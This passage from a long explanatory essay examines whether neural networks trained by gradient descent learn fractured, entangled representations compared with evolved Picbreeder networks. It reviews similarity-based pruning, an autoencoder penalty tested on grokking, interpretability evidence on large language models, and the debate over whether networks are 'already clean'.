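where p is the probability of a situation and R is the reward the agent earns in it. A situation that never occurs in training has a probability of zero, so it drops out of the sum. Two agents can have the same score even if one would cope with that situation and the other would fail completely. Natural evolution has no such list of situations. Unexpected events keep happening to real lineages, and those that cannot cope disappear, whether or not anyone could have predicted the event.

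The formula's limit is real, but the argument doesn't show that evolution avoids it. Selection acts only on what has already happened. It can favour a general ability to adapt if surprises keep coming and have something in common, which is also when canalization helps. That ability may not help with a new kind of surprise, and most species that have ever lived are extinct. Computer evolution with a fixed set of tests has the same limitation as reinforcement learning with a fixed set of situations.

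*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concludes from this argument that adaptation needs both optimisation, for well-defined problems, and open-ended evolution, to search for new kinds of solution.

Sufficiently varied training data could have the same effect as a varied evolutionary history. A network trained on a rule in many different settings is less able to rely on a separate trick for each. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that large models may represent well-covered topics in a more unified way than sparsely covered ones, though they offer this only as a possible explanation for mixed evidence. The parity experiment gives similar evidence on a very small scale, since PPO failed when the cases arrived in stages but succeeded when it could train on all the six-bit cases from the start.

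Varied data doesn't remove the limit, because people can only include situations they have recorded or can simulate. It does make evolution and training less fundamentally different, since both depend on how well past variety represents future situations. Generating new situations automatically could extend that variety, as POET does with its obstacle courses. But each network has to be exposed to the variety, and POET's walkers remained specialists.

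## Can gradient descent be led to the same structure?

Kumar and colleagues left open whether an unusual form of gradient descent could lead to networks like Picbreeder's. Two groups made partial progress towards this in 2026. Do and colleagues pruned trained networks until the remaining neurons looked more orderly, and Sheppard and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises irregular neurons. Both groups trained networks to match a fixed picture, without mutation or selection.

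### Pruning neurons that look alike

Do and colleagues had got partly symmetric patterns out of gradient descent by starting it on the skull's evolved wiring. Since that wiring came from Picbreeder, they then looked for a way to find good wiring without it. Their method, similarity-based pruning, starts with a fully connected network that gradient descent has trained to draw the picture. Each round has three steps:

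1. For every neuron, find the neuron in the same layer whose pattern resembles its own most.
2. If the resemblance is above a threshold, pick one of the two at random and set all the weights into and out of it to zero.
3. Train the remaining weights further, starting from their current values.

Resemblance here is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns differ only in strength and 0 when they don't overlap at all.

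Two rounds shrank the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons produced clearer shapes, many of them symmetric. Do and colleagues also used three standard pruning methods to cut networks to similar sizes, and those networks stayed disorganised. They conclude that it matters more which connections remain than how many.

The threshold is low, however, at 1 divided by the number of active neurons in the layer. In a layer of 20, a similarity of 0.05 is enough. Most neurons will be at least that similar to another in the layer, so each round should remove about half of every layer. Halving the neurons in every layer leaves about a quarter of the weights, which fits the skull network's drop from 5,477 weights to 1,404 and then 343. Without a control that removes half of the neurons at random in each round, we can't tell whether choosing similar neurons matters or whether removing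 whole neurons in stages and retraining would be enough.

### Scoring a network by changing its weights

To avoid judging order by eye, Do and colleagues turned the weight sweep into a score. They add 0.5 to one non-zero weight, leave the others alone, redraw the picture and show it to a vision-language model. The score is

number of weights that pass ÷ number of non-zero weights

and a weight passes if the model judges that the picture still shows the same thing.

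| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three standard pruning methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Similarity-based pruning, trained with Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based pruning, trained with Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| The same, with more accurate Muon steps | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Muon is a newer form of gradient descent that evens out each step so that a few directions in a layer's weights don't dominate it. It also reached a lower loss than Adam on the skull, and Do and colleagues think that better optimisation leads to better organisation. The highest scores in their results are 0.63 for the skull, 0.86 for the butterfly and 0.57 for the apple. These most likely belong to the original Picbreeder networks, although Do and colleagues don't mention them when discussing the results. If so, even the best pruned networks scored less than half as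 high as the evolved ones.

By the definition above, a weight that does nothing passes, because changing it still leaves a skull. It would then score as well as a weight that opens the skull's mouth, so a network with many nearly idle weights could score well without having any useful controls.

In the instructions that Do and colleagues print, the vision-language model is instead asked whether the altered picture shows a meaningful change, such as a new part or a different shape, and told to ignore noise and slight changes of colour. If a "yes" scores the point, idle weights score nothing. But the instructions also count a change in what the object is, so a weight that turned the skull into something else could also score. These two versions of the score reward nearly opposite things, and Do and colleagues don't reconcile them.

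A better test would require both a noticeable change in the picture and a result that is still a good skull. It would also scale the adjustment to the size of the weight, because adding 0.5 is drastic for a weight of 0.1 and minor for a weight of 5. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the score is imperfect but defend it for comparing networks, since it ranks them much as the pictures of their neurons would. That use is reasonable, but the scores don't measure what share of a network's weights are useful controls.

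### One layer too many

The number of layers also matters. Do and colleagues varied the number by up to three in either direction, keeping everything else the same. For each picture, the score peaked at one depth and dropped quickly on both sides. The best depth for the skull was 12 layers, and the order disappeared with 11 or 13.

The converted Picbreeder skull also has 12 layers before its output, so evolution may have supplied the right depth. For a new picture, Do and colleagues estimate the depth from how well the image file compresses, assuming that a richer picture needs more steps. The estimate is usually within six layers of the best depth, which narrows the search, but an error of one layer was enough to lose the skull's order.

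With the depth tuned this way, the method also produced symmetric patterns and meaningful weight sweeps for pictures from outside Picbreeder, including a car and a cat. This is useful evidence because nobody had previously evolved a tidy network for those pictures. The method succeeded only partially on a scene with a red cube and a yellow sphere, and did worse on a realistic butterfly against a background.

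Do and colleagues also trained a single network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to select the picture. After the same pruning, they found no order in the network. They attribute this to the different depths that the three pictures need. The result doesn't rule out that varied training helps, since a skull and an apple have much less in common than different skulls would.

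Do and colleagues explain the narrow range by counting solutions. Suppose a task consists of P reusable parts, and the network has L layers of W neurons. By their estimate, orderly solutions make up at most

W × (W − 1) × … × (W − P + 1) ÷ W^(P × L)

of all the solutions that fit the data. For three parts and two layers, this is 0.26 per cent when each layer has six neurons and 0.04 per cent when it has 12. Every spare neuron adds many more ways to do the job messily than to do it tidily.

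They tested this on small networks that had to combine three striped patterns, and called a network orderly if most of its first-layer neurons responded to a single pattern. Training from random weights produced orderly networks most often with six neurons per layer, and less often as the layers got wider. At every size, orderly solutions were flatter than fractured ones, meaning that small changes to the weights raised the loss less. So the preference for broad peaks, which made no difference in the |x| example, might favour order in this task.

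The formula doesn't explain the skull, though. It gives the best depth as log₂(P + 1), rounded up, so a best depth of 12 would mean the skull has at least 2,048 parts, far more than a network with 343 weights could represent separately. Do and colleagues also argue that almost every solution is orderly at the best size, which contradicts their own estimate of 0.26 per cent. The stripe experiment is better evidence. It suggests that spare neurons make fracture more likely, which fits the idea that Picbreeder's networks benefited from starting small.

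### Other ways to measure order

Do and colleagues also measured how much the features in a layer overlap. The measure is zero when all the features are at right angles, and it was lower in the pruned networks. That is unsurprising, because the pruning removes neurons that resemble each other. Low overlap also doesn't guarantee that each neuron carries a single quantity. In the earlier example of a hidden basis, one neuron carried s + t and another s − t. If s and t are equally strong and don't overlap, the two mixtures are also at right angles, so their overlap is zero even though both neurons mix s and t.

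Kevin Xu's undergraduate thesis, *Measuring and Mitigating Fractured Entangled Representations in Neural Networks* (2026), applies image-analysis techniques such as total variation to a network's activations, according to Sheppard and colleagues. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, and a row with 0, 1, 0, 1 has 3. This should detect the erratic detail in the networks that gradient descent trained. However, evenly spaced stripes also have a high total variation, even though a CPPN can draw them with one sine neuron. Total variation also doesn't show whether two neurons do the same job.

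A more general approach comes from Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, who define structure through compression. Take two pieces of a computer program that each contain the same long block of code once. On its own, neither piece gets shorter if the programmer turns the block into a reusable function. When the pieces are combined, a shared function does save space, so the best description of the whole contains something that the best descriptions of the parts did not. For an object x made of parts a and b, they define the amount of new structure as

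C = K(mₓ | mₐ, m_b)

where each m is the model that captures the regularities of that object or part in the most economical way, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces mₓ from the other two. C is close to zero if b only reuses what a already contains, and also if a and b have nothing to do with each other.

This is close to the idea of representing each concept once. But the definition applies to objects such as strings and images, and a picture can contain shared structure that the network drawing it doesn't use. For example, the trained skull network draws a nearly symmetric image using hidden neurons that aren't symmetric. K also can't be computed exactly, so Elmoznino and colleagues use approximations. They still showed that a program can search for structure directly. When they specified how structure should build up across scales and optimised strings and images to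 match, they got nested patterns and pictures that resemble abstract art.

### A penalty for patterns that don't compress

Sheppard and colleagues also treat compressibility as a sign of order, but they apply it inside the network during training. Their unified factored organizer, or UFO, is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and tries to reconstruct it on the other side. It can do this well only if its inputs share patterns. Here the inputs are the activations of the main network, which trains to minimise

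total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

The task loss is the usual difference from the target picture. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the main network's activations and the autoencoder's copies of them, and λ sets its weight. The method first rescales each neuron's activations to the same average and spread, because otherwise the main network could reduce this error just by making its activations smaller.

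One version compresses a single neuron's complete pattern from 65,536 pixel values to two numbers, with the help of a label that gives the neuron's layer and activation function. The other compresses the activity of a whole layer at a single pixel to four numbers. The first is closer to what makes Picbreeder's neurons look tidy, but it needs a slot for every possible input, so it can't be used for large tasks. The second needs only as many slots as the layer has neurons.

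Each training step makes two updates. The first changes only the main network, to reduce the total loss. The second trains the autoencoder, but only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Suppose a neuron's squared errors at four pixels are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.93. The last makes up 93 per cent of the total, so an autoencoder trained on all four would mostly learn to copy the irregular spot, and the penalty on that spot would fade. In the version for single neurons, the autoencoder learns only from the quarter of the pixels with the lowest errors, which here is the first pixel. The main network's loss still includes all four errors, so the network has to change the irregular spot itself.

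Sheppard and colleagues leave the penalty off for the first 1,000 steps and raise it gradually until step 5,000, so the network can start learning the picture first. Training an autoencoder alongside a network is an older idea, and they cite a similar method from 2019. They add the selective update, the application of the method to single neurons and attention, and the link to Picbreeder.

### Tidier butterflies, some of the time

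Sheppard and colleagues tried both versions on the Picbreeder butterfly. In the successful runs, more hidden neurons were symmetric than after ordinary training, and some showed clear features of the butterfly. Both networks reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less well. Even the network trained without the penalty had a few partly symmetric neurons, which may give the autoencoder a starting point.

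The quality of the patterns depended on the random starting weights, and an unlucky start or badly chosen settings could prevent the network from drawing the butterfly properly. Sheppard and colleagues found their settings by trial and error and show selected networks, so we don't know how often the method works. They tested it on only one picture.

They also show only the neurons' patterns, not weight sweeps. A penalised network could have symmetric neurons and still lack a weight that changes both wings together.

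Another weakness of the single-neuron version is that it produced many neurons with nearly the same pattern. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because copies are as easy to compress as the original. Separate copies of one feature still count as fracture, even if each copy is regular. Similarity-based pruning removes copies but doesn't directly penalise irregular patterns, so the two methods might work better together.

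### Learning to divide on a clock

Sheppard and colleagues then looked for an effect that doesn't depend on visual judgement. They used grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022, in small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) learning arithmetic.

The task was division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and starts again from 0 after 96, like the hours on a clock. Here 3 ÷ 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, and 100 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems and had to solve the other half without having seen the answers.

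In a typical run with ordinary training, the network got at least 99 per cent of the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but it got almost none of the other problems right for tens of thousands of steps. Its accuracy on those problems then rose, passing 99 per cent after about 79,000 steps. It couldn't have done this by only memorising the training problems, so it must have found something that holds for all the problems.

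Gradient descent can find very regular structure. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had learned modular addition. The network treated numbers as rotations around a circle. On a circle with 97 positions, for example, turning by 60 and then by 50 ends at position 13, which is 60 + 50 modulo 97. This structure had been forming gradually for a long time before the network's accuracy rose. Gradient descent found the algorithm by optimizing one fixed objective, without evolution.

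Nanda and colleagues trained their network with the help of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so discourages solutions that need large ones. Sheppard and colleagues ran their method with and without it. They applied the penalty either to neurons or to attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each symbol in the problem influences the calculation. They ran each setting eight times. The table shows the median number of steps to 99 per cent accuracy on the unseen problems and, where some runs failed, the number that succeeded.

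| What the autoencoder compresses | Selective update | Update on everything | Random, never updated | Selective update, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron at a time | 48,000 (7 of 8) | 79,000 | 92,000 | 1 of 8 succeeded |
| One attention link at a time | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 succeeded | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| A layer's neurons | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 | 66,000 |
| A layer's attention | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 | 16,000 |

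Without an autoencoder, the network took 98,000 steps with weight decay and 1,255,000 steps without weight decay. The best version was about 12 times faster with weight decay and 114 times faster without it.

These effects are large, and with weight decay every selective version beat ordinary training. But the comparison somewhat favours the method. It counts only the main network's steps, not the extra computation for the autoencoder. The researchers also tuned the penalty for each version but used a single strength of weight decay, which they chose because it made the ordinary network generalise reliably after about 100,000 steps. Stronger weight decay might have narrowed the gap.

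The penalty can also do harm. Without weight decay, the ordinary network succeeded in all eight runs, but with the penalty on single neurons, only one run succeeded within four million steps.

### Why did a random autoencoder help?

One control used an autoencoder with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about regular patterns. Yet when it compressed a layer's neurons, the network generalised after 41,000 steps instead of 98,000, which is 85 per cent of the reduction that the trained autoencoder achieved. For a layer's attention, the figure was about 76 per cent.

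Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the narrow middle layer may itself be useful. The activity for every problem has to pass through the same two numbers, so it can differ between problems in only a few shared ways, which leaves the network less room to treat each problem as a separate case. They cite concurrent work by Kazanskii that supports this. Kazanskii's method pushes each layer's activity towards a few main directions, without a trained autoencoder, and made transformers generalise about twice as fast.

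Much of the effect on whole layers therefore seems to come from a general pressure towards simple activity rather than a learned model of good representation. Learning still matters, because when the autoencoder compressed single attention links, a random one prevented seven of eight runs from generalising, while the trained one gave the fastest results of all. How it learns matters too, because for whole layers an autoencoder that learned from everything did worse than an untrained one. This fits the worry that the autoencoder adapts to the main network's irregular activity instead of correcting it.

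Faster generalisation is good evidence that the penalty improves what the network learns, but it covers only part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by a unified factored representation. The same rule solves every modular division problem, so the task rewards a network for handling them all in a unified way. The task has no independent concepts to keep apart, such as an apple's size and the angle of its stem, so it can't show whether the penalty reduces entanglement.

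### Is open-ended search still necessary?

Kumar and colleagues suspected that Picbreeder's networks were orderly in large part because it reached them by an indirect route, with no fixed goal. Sheppard and colleagues think a suitable penalty may put gradient descent on a better route even with a fixed goal.

The grokking results count against the claim that open-ended search is necessary. Ordinary gradient descent found a general solution to modular division in all eight runs, even without weight decay, though it took more than a million steps. Power and colleagues found that the number of steps rises exponentially as the training set shrinks, so gradient descent may take impractically long when data are scarce.

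The evidence that evolution is unnecessary is weaker for the pictures. No network trained by gradient descent has matched the evolved ones, and some of the help given to gradient descent came from evolution. For example, Sheppard and colleagues gave their butterfly network the shape and activation functions of the Picbreeder original. Do and colleagues' results for the car and the cat are the best evidence that gradient descent can find some order without such help, but getting them required searching for the right network depth.

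These results fit Freeborn's (2026) argument in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that fragmentation is the default, because a deep network can fit its data in many ways and training usually finds a patchwork first. Once the predictions are good enough, little pushes the network to unify its parts. Unification typically happens only when something strongly favours simpler solutions. Weight decay, pruning and the autoencoder's penalty could all do this, as could Picbreeder's tiny starting networks and its visitors' preference for symmetry.

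On this view, open-ended search is one of several ways to favour simple solutions. It helped produce one of the others, because Sheppard and colleagues based their penalty on the regular patterns they saw in Picbreeder's neurons. The penalty also works only when someone supplies a target, whereas Picbreeder's visitors found both the butterfly and a tidy way to draw it.

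## Do large language models have fractured representations?

Researchers can't check a large language model on every prompt the way they could check the small transformer on every modular division problem, so the evidence on fracture in large models is indirect. It comes from the models' mistakes, their abilities, and the parts of their internal workings that researchers have traced. Stanley said on The Jim Rutt Show that he would bet that large models have fractured representations, but that he needs more evidence to be sure.

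### From a picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues draw an analogy, which they call imperfect, between the skull picture and everything a language model can do. A pixel's coordinates correspond to a prompt, and its colour corresponds to the answer. The evolved network is like a human brain, and the network trained by gradient descent is like a language model that has learned to copy the brain's answers.

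By this analogy, a language model with perfect scores could be fractured, but the analogy doesn't show how likely that is. The skull network had no held-out data on which fracture could make it do worse. A language model trains on a tiny fraction of the prompts people might type, and a mechanism that works only for familiar cases will fail on some of the others, so fracture can make the model perform worse.

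A language model also gets many more examples of each regularity. Suppose a network must add two numbers from 0 to 99 for a thousand kinds of object. That makes 10,000 sums and ten million combinations of a sum and an object. Storing every combination separately would use an enormous number of weights, while a procedure that ignores the object needs to be learned only once. This makes extreme fracture unlikely, but not milder forms. Ten separate adding procedures, each covering a hundred kinds of object, would use only ten times as many weights as one.

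Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might help. A network trained on two skulls, then eight, then trillions might eventually represent all skulls as symmetric, or it might just become a larger patchwork with a lower loss. Sheppard and colleagues cite Morris and colleagues (2026), who argue that language models memorise their training data until there is too much of it for their size, then begin to generalise in a transition that resembles grokking. That is encouraging, but a model can generalise using either one rule or several overlapping ones.

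The order in which language models learn may fracture their representations. Children learn arithmetic before calculus, but a language model is trained on both at the same time. Kumar and colleagues argue that the model needs some arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to build on, so it may develop a separate version of arithmetic for calculus. They haven't tested this. They are also unsure whether fracturing is better or worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. The division could keep unrelated skills apart, or it could make several experts learn the same skill separately.

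### Right about pencils, wrong about chickens

Kumar and colleagues looked for fracture by giving models pairs of requests that seem to need the same skill. The models got one request right every time and the other wrong every time.

| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | adding 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers | adding 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese |
| GPT-4o (April 2025) | replacing the 1st, 3rd, 5th and 7th numbers in a list | replacing the 1st, 3rd, 5th and 7th words in a sentence |
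| GPT-4o's image generator (March 2025) | drawing a man's hand with an extra thumb | drawing an ape's hand with an extra thumb |

These results come from old models, and GPT-4 already added the animals correctly. Kumar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have improved either because it has a single procedure for adding or because it has separate procedures that now cover more cases.

They made three attempts at each version of the two text tasks. If both versions were equally hard and a model got three of the six answers right, all three would fall on the same version by chance one time in ten. The pairs are also illustrations, not a random sample of tasks.

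Even a reliable difference wouldn't prove that a model has two mechanisms. GPT-3 answered that there were ten animals. A single, correct adding procedure would give that answer if an earlier part of the network had encoded two ducks as three, since 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to disable the neurons that add pencils and see whether the model could still add chickens.

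Grammar also complicates the word task. The sentence began "I am", and GPT-4o replaced "I" with "You" or "We" but also changed "am", which it was supposed to leave alone. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that grammar and instruction-following are entangled. But the number task had no grammar to preserve, so a model could count positions correctly in both tasks and still change "am" because of a strong tendency to write grammatical sentences. Grammar doesn't explain every error, though, because one of the answers also had too many words.

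More recently, Dong and colleagues' *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2026) showed, according to Sheppard and colleagues, that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. This is stronger evidence than a few chosen examples, but its implications depend on whether the errors are random or recur on the same wordings. A model that failed at random on 2 per cent of prompts, whatever the wording, would pass a single prompt 98 per cent of the time but ten versions in a row only about 82 per cent of the time. That drop would not show sensitivity to wording, which requires repeated failures on the same wordings. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, so the figure does not establish how consistent the newest models are.

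Behaviour is therefore weak evidence for or against fractured representations. Inconsistent behaviour can have other causes, and the trained skull network is fractured even though its behaviour is consistent.

### Rules of thumb in Othello and arithmetic

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Although it only had to predict moves, it came to encode the state of the board. The researcher jylin04 and others later found that it tracked the board using many local rules. Under one rule that Kumar and colleagues quote, if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the other player.

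In Othello, a move captures any unbroken line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. This rule is the same everywhere on the board, so a network with separate rules for particular squares is fractured in roughly the sense Kumar and colleagues mean. Such separate rules are better evidence of fracture than a wrong answer, because they are part of the network's mechanism.

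Some duplication in a large language model may come from the network's design rather than from gradient descent. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, but it has no built-in way to apply the same weights at every square of a board that it encodes internally. Evolving the weights wouldn't remove duplication that comes from the design.

The evidence from arithmetic is similar but less clear. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues, in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules that each applied only in certain cases, such as a particular range of numbers. They also cite Anthropic research showing that its Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by estimating that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92.

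A network that makes a rough estimate need not be fractured. It could combine the estimate with an exact calculation of the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Two parts that do different jobs and combine their results are closer to a factored design than a fractured one. The design would be fractured if the network had one such pair of parts for adding pencils and another for adding chickens.

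Unfamiliar versions of a task test this more directly. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models did much worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10. In base 9, the sum 27 + 15 is 43, because a carry represents nine instead of ten. A single general procedure for adding would need only that change. But most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, at least at first, so worse performance doesn't show that a model lacks a general procedure.

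### Do different models learn the same map?

One argument for optimism is that large networks seem to become more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Researchers can test this by checking whether two networks represent the same things as similar. If one network's activity for "dog" is closest to its activity for "wolf", the same should be true in the other network. Kumar and colleagues cite this hypothesis when describing the belief that representation improves with scale.

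If it is right, a large model's organisation depends less on its random starting weights than the small |x| network's did. That counts against the idea that large models are arbitrary patchworks. But networks can also converge on a fractured solution. For example, a network that handles positive and negative numbers separately places 2 closer to 1 than to −2, even though 2 and −2 have the same absolute value. Two such networks could give every number the same neighbours and both still be fractured.

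Other researchers have found that, within individual models, the activity for related inputs can lie along orderly curves or surfaces, called manifolds. *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes days of the week arranged in a circle and colours arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Gurnee and colleagues, reports a similar structure for counting. Sheppard and colleagues, who are otherwise sympathetic to the fracture hypothesis, take such findings as a sign that language models have learned good representations of these topics.

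The days of the week repeat, so they fit on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, moving forward three days from any day means turning three sevenths of the way around. For example, this turn takes Friday to Monday. A network that always counted days this way would have a unified representation of the skill.

The circle alone doesn't show that a model uses the same mechanism across tasks. A model could arrange the days neatly and still use one mechanism to answer questions about calendars and another to plan a delivery. Goodfire calls finding manifolds "only half the battle" because researchers also need to know how the network computes with them. Days, colours and small numbers are also very common in training data, so we would expect the least fracture there. Results on these topics are therefore weak evidence about rarer ones.

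Curved representations also make the skull's sweeps harder to repeat on a large model. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday lies inside the circle and represents no day at all. In a model of a car on a hill, Goodfire found that moving the activity in a straight line between two car positions produced garbled output along the way. So a change that garbles the output doesn't show that a representation lacks order, because the change may not have followed the representation's curve.

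### "Neural networks are already clean"

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes the most ambitious case for order in large models. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence that neural networks are tangled. He helped produce that evidence, and he presents the new argument as a working hypothesis.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Kumar and colleagues suggested in 2025 that superposition and polysemantic neurons are probably consequences of fractured, entangled circuitry.

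Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He also re-examined the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should read it back out, but Cammarata reports that none of them do.

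He then retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the improved versions. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly easy to interpret. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might respond to all kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

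Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and finds that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact shares depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity the audit includes.

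He attributes many of the apparent mixtures to how neurons develop during training, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected unrelated things.

### Testing the neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, followed the essay with measurements on another Qwen model. Switching off the 92.2 per cent of neurons in the model's experts that were least active at each step raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had either a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were truly polysemantic.

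They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Using only the description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy comparison, but the descriptions also passed a harder test. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with activity predicted from its description, they undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching it off.

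The small rise in average loss may include much larger rises on unusual text. The average could also rise by 2.9 per cent if the loss nearly quadrupled on one word in a hundred and stayed the same on the others. Kumar and colleagues expect the most fracture in rare cases, so an average over ordinary text is a poor way to detect it.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A description of what such a model does with a single word may therefore involve a very large number of neurons, even if each is easy to describe. The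 count doesn't tell us whether the extra neurons hold more knowledge or more copies of the same knowledge.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides evidence on entanglement by examining what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In its samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. One neuron in a Llama model looked polysemantic because it responded to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it added the name "John" to the output.

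These results weaken the case for entanglement in single neurons and remove much of the support that Kumar and colleagues drew from polysemantic neurons. But many researchers are unconvinced by the larger claim that networks are clean. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads related research at Google DeepMind, also disputes the essay.

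### A network of clear neurons can still be fractured

These measurements can miss a single rule that is split between neurons, as in the fractured |x| network. One of its neurons handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones. Each has one function, a short description predicts its activity perfectly, and neither mixes unrelated concepts, so both are clean by the standards of Cammarata and Tigges.

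The same question arises for the larger versions of InceptionV1, where separate neurons respond to particular kinds of car. The network might represent wheels once, with all of those neurons getting their information about wheels from the same earlier neurons, or many times, with each having its own wheel detectors. A list of what every neuron responds to might not show which is the case, particularly if it describes all the wheel detectors the same way.

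Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, because the model recalled facts through several paths. The neurons on those paths generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could interpret them. The paths might be separate copies of the same fact, which would count as fracture, or they might contribute different clues that the model combines.

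Sheppard and colleagues generalize this objection, arguing that research on the inner workings of networks mostly describes representations without asking whether they are good. When researchers can't make sense of a network, they tend to blame their tools and rarely consider that the network might have learned a jumble of rules. Sheppard and colleagues don't claim that every unreadable representation is bad, and they explicitly avoid treating polysemantic neurons as a sign of fracture.

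By Sheppard and colleagues' own standard, orderly manifolds and readable neurons in large models should count as at least some evidence against widespread fracture. They use regularity as a sign of quality when they train networks with their autoencoder penalty, and they suggest that ease of interpretation may sometimes be a sign that a representation is unified. The objection is still right that describing a representation does not settle whether it is fractured.

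The neuron studies most need tests on unfamiliar material. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked for tests on nonsense text and on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, because a good theory should predict what happens in novel situations as well as explain familiar ones. Such tests would also help test the fracture hypothesis. When the model has to apply a rule in a new setting, a neuron with a clear role in ordinary text might keep that role, or an unrelated set of neurons might take over.

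### The test of new mathematics

Events have already tested one prediction by Kumar and colleagues, who expected fracture to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little training data, and to make models clumsy with new material there. They compared two students who both get top marks in a mathematics olympiad, only one of whom later makes discoveries. On The Jim Rutt Show, Stanley asked where all the new mathematics was if language models were doing so well at olympiad problems.

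In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space is needed to turn a needle.

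A month later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two similar-looking quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table efficiently. The proofs show that no efficient method exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

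The proofs answer Stanley's question, and in mathematics the prediction that models would be clumsy at the frontier has failed. Either large models are less fractured than he and his colleagues feared, or fracture is less of an obstacle to discovery. We can't determine which from the proofs, because they are outputs and don't show the models' internal representations.

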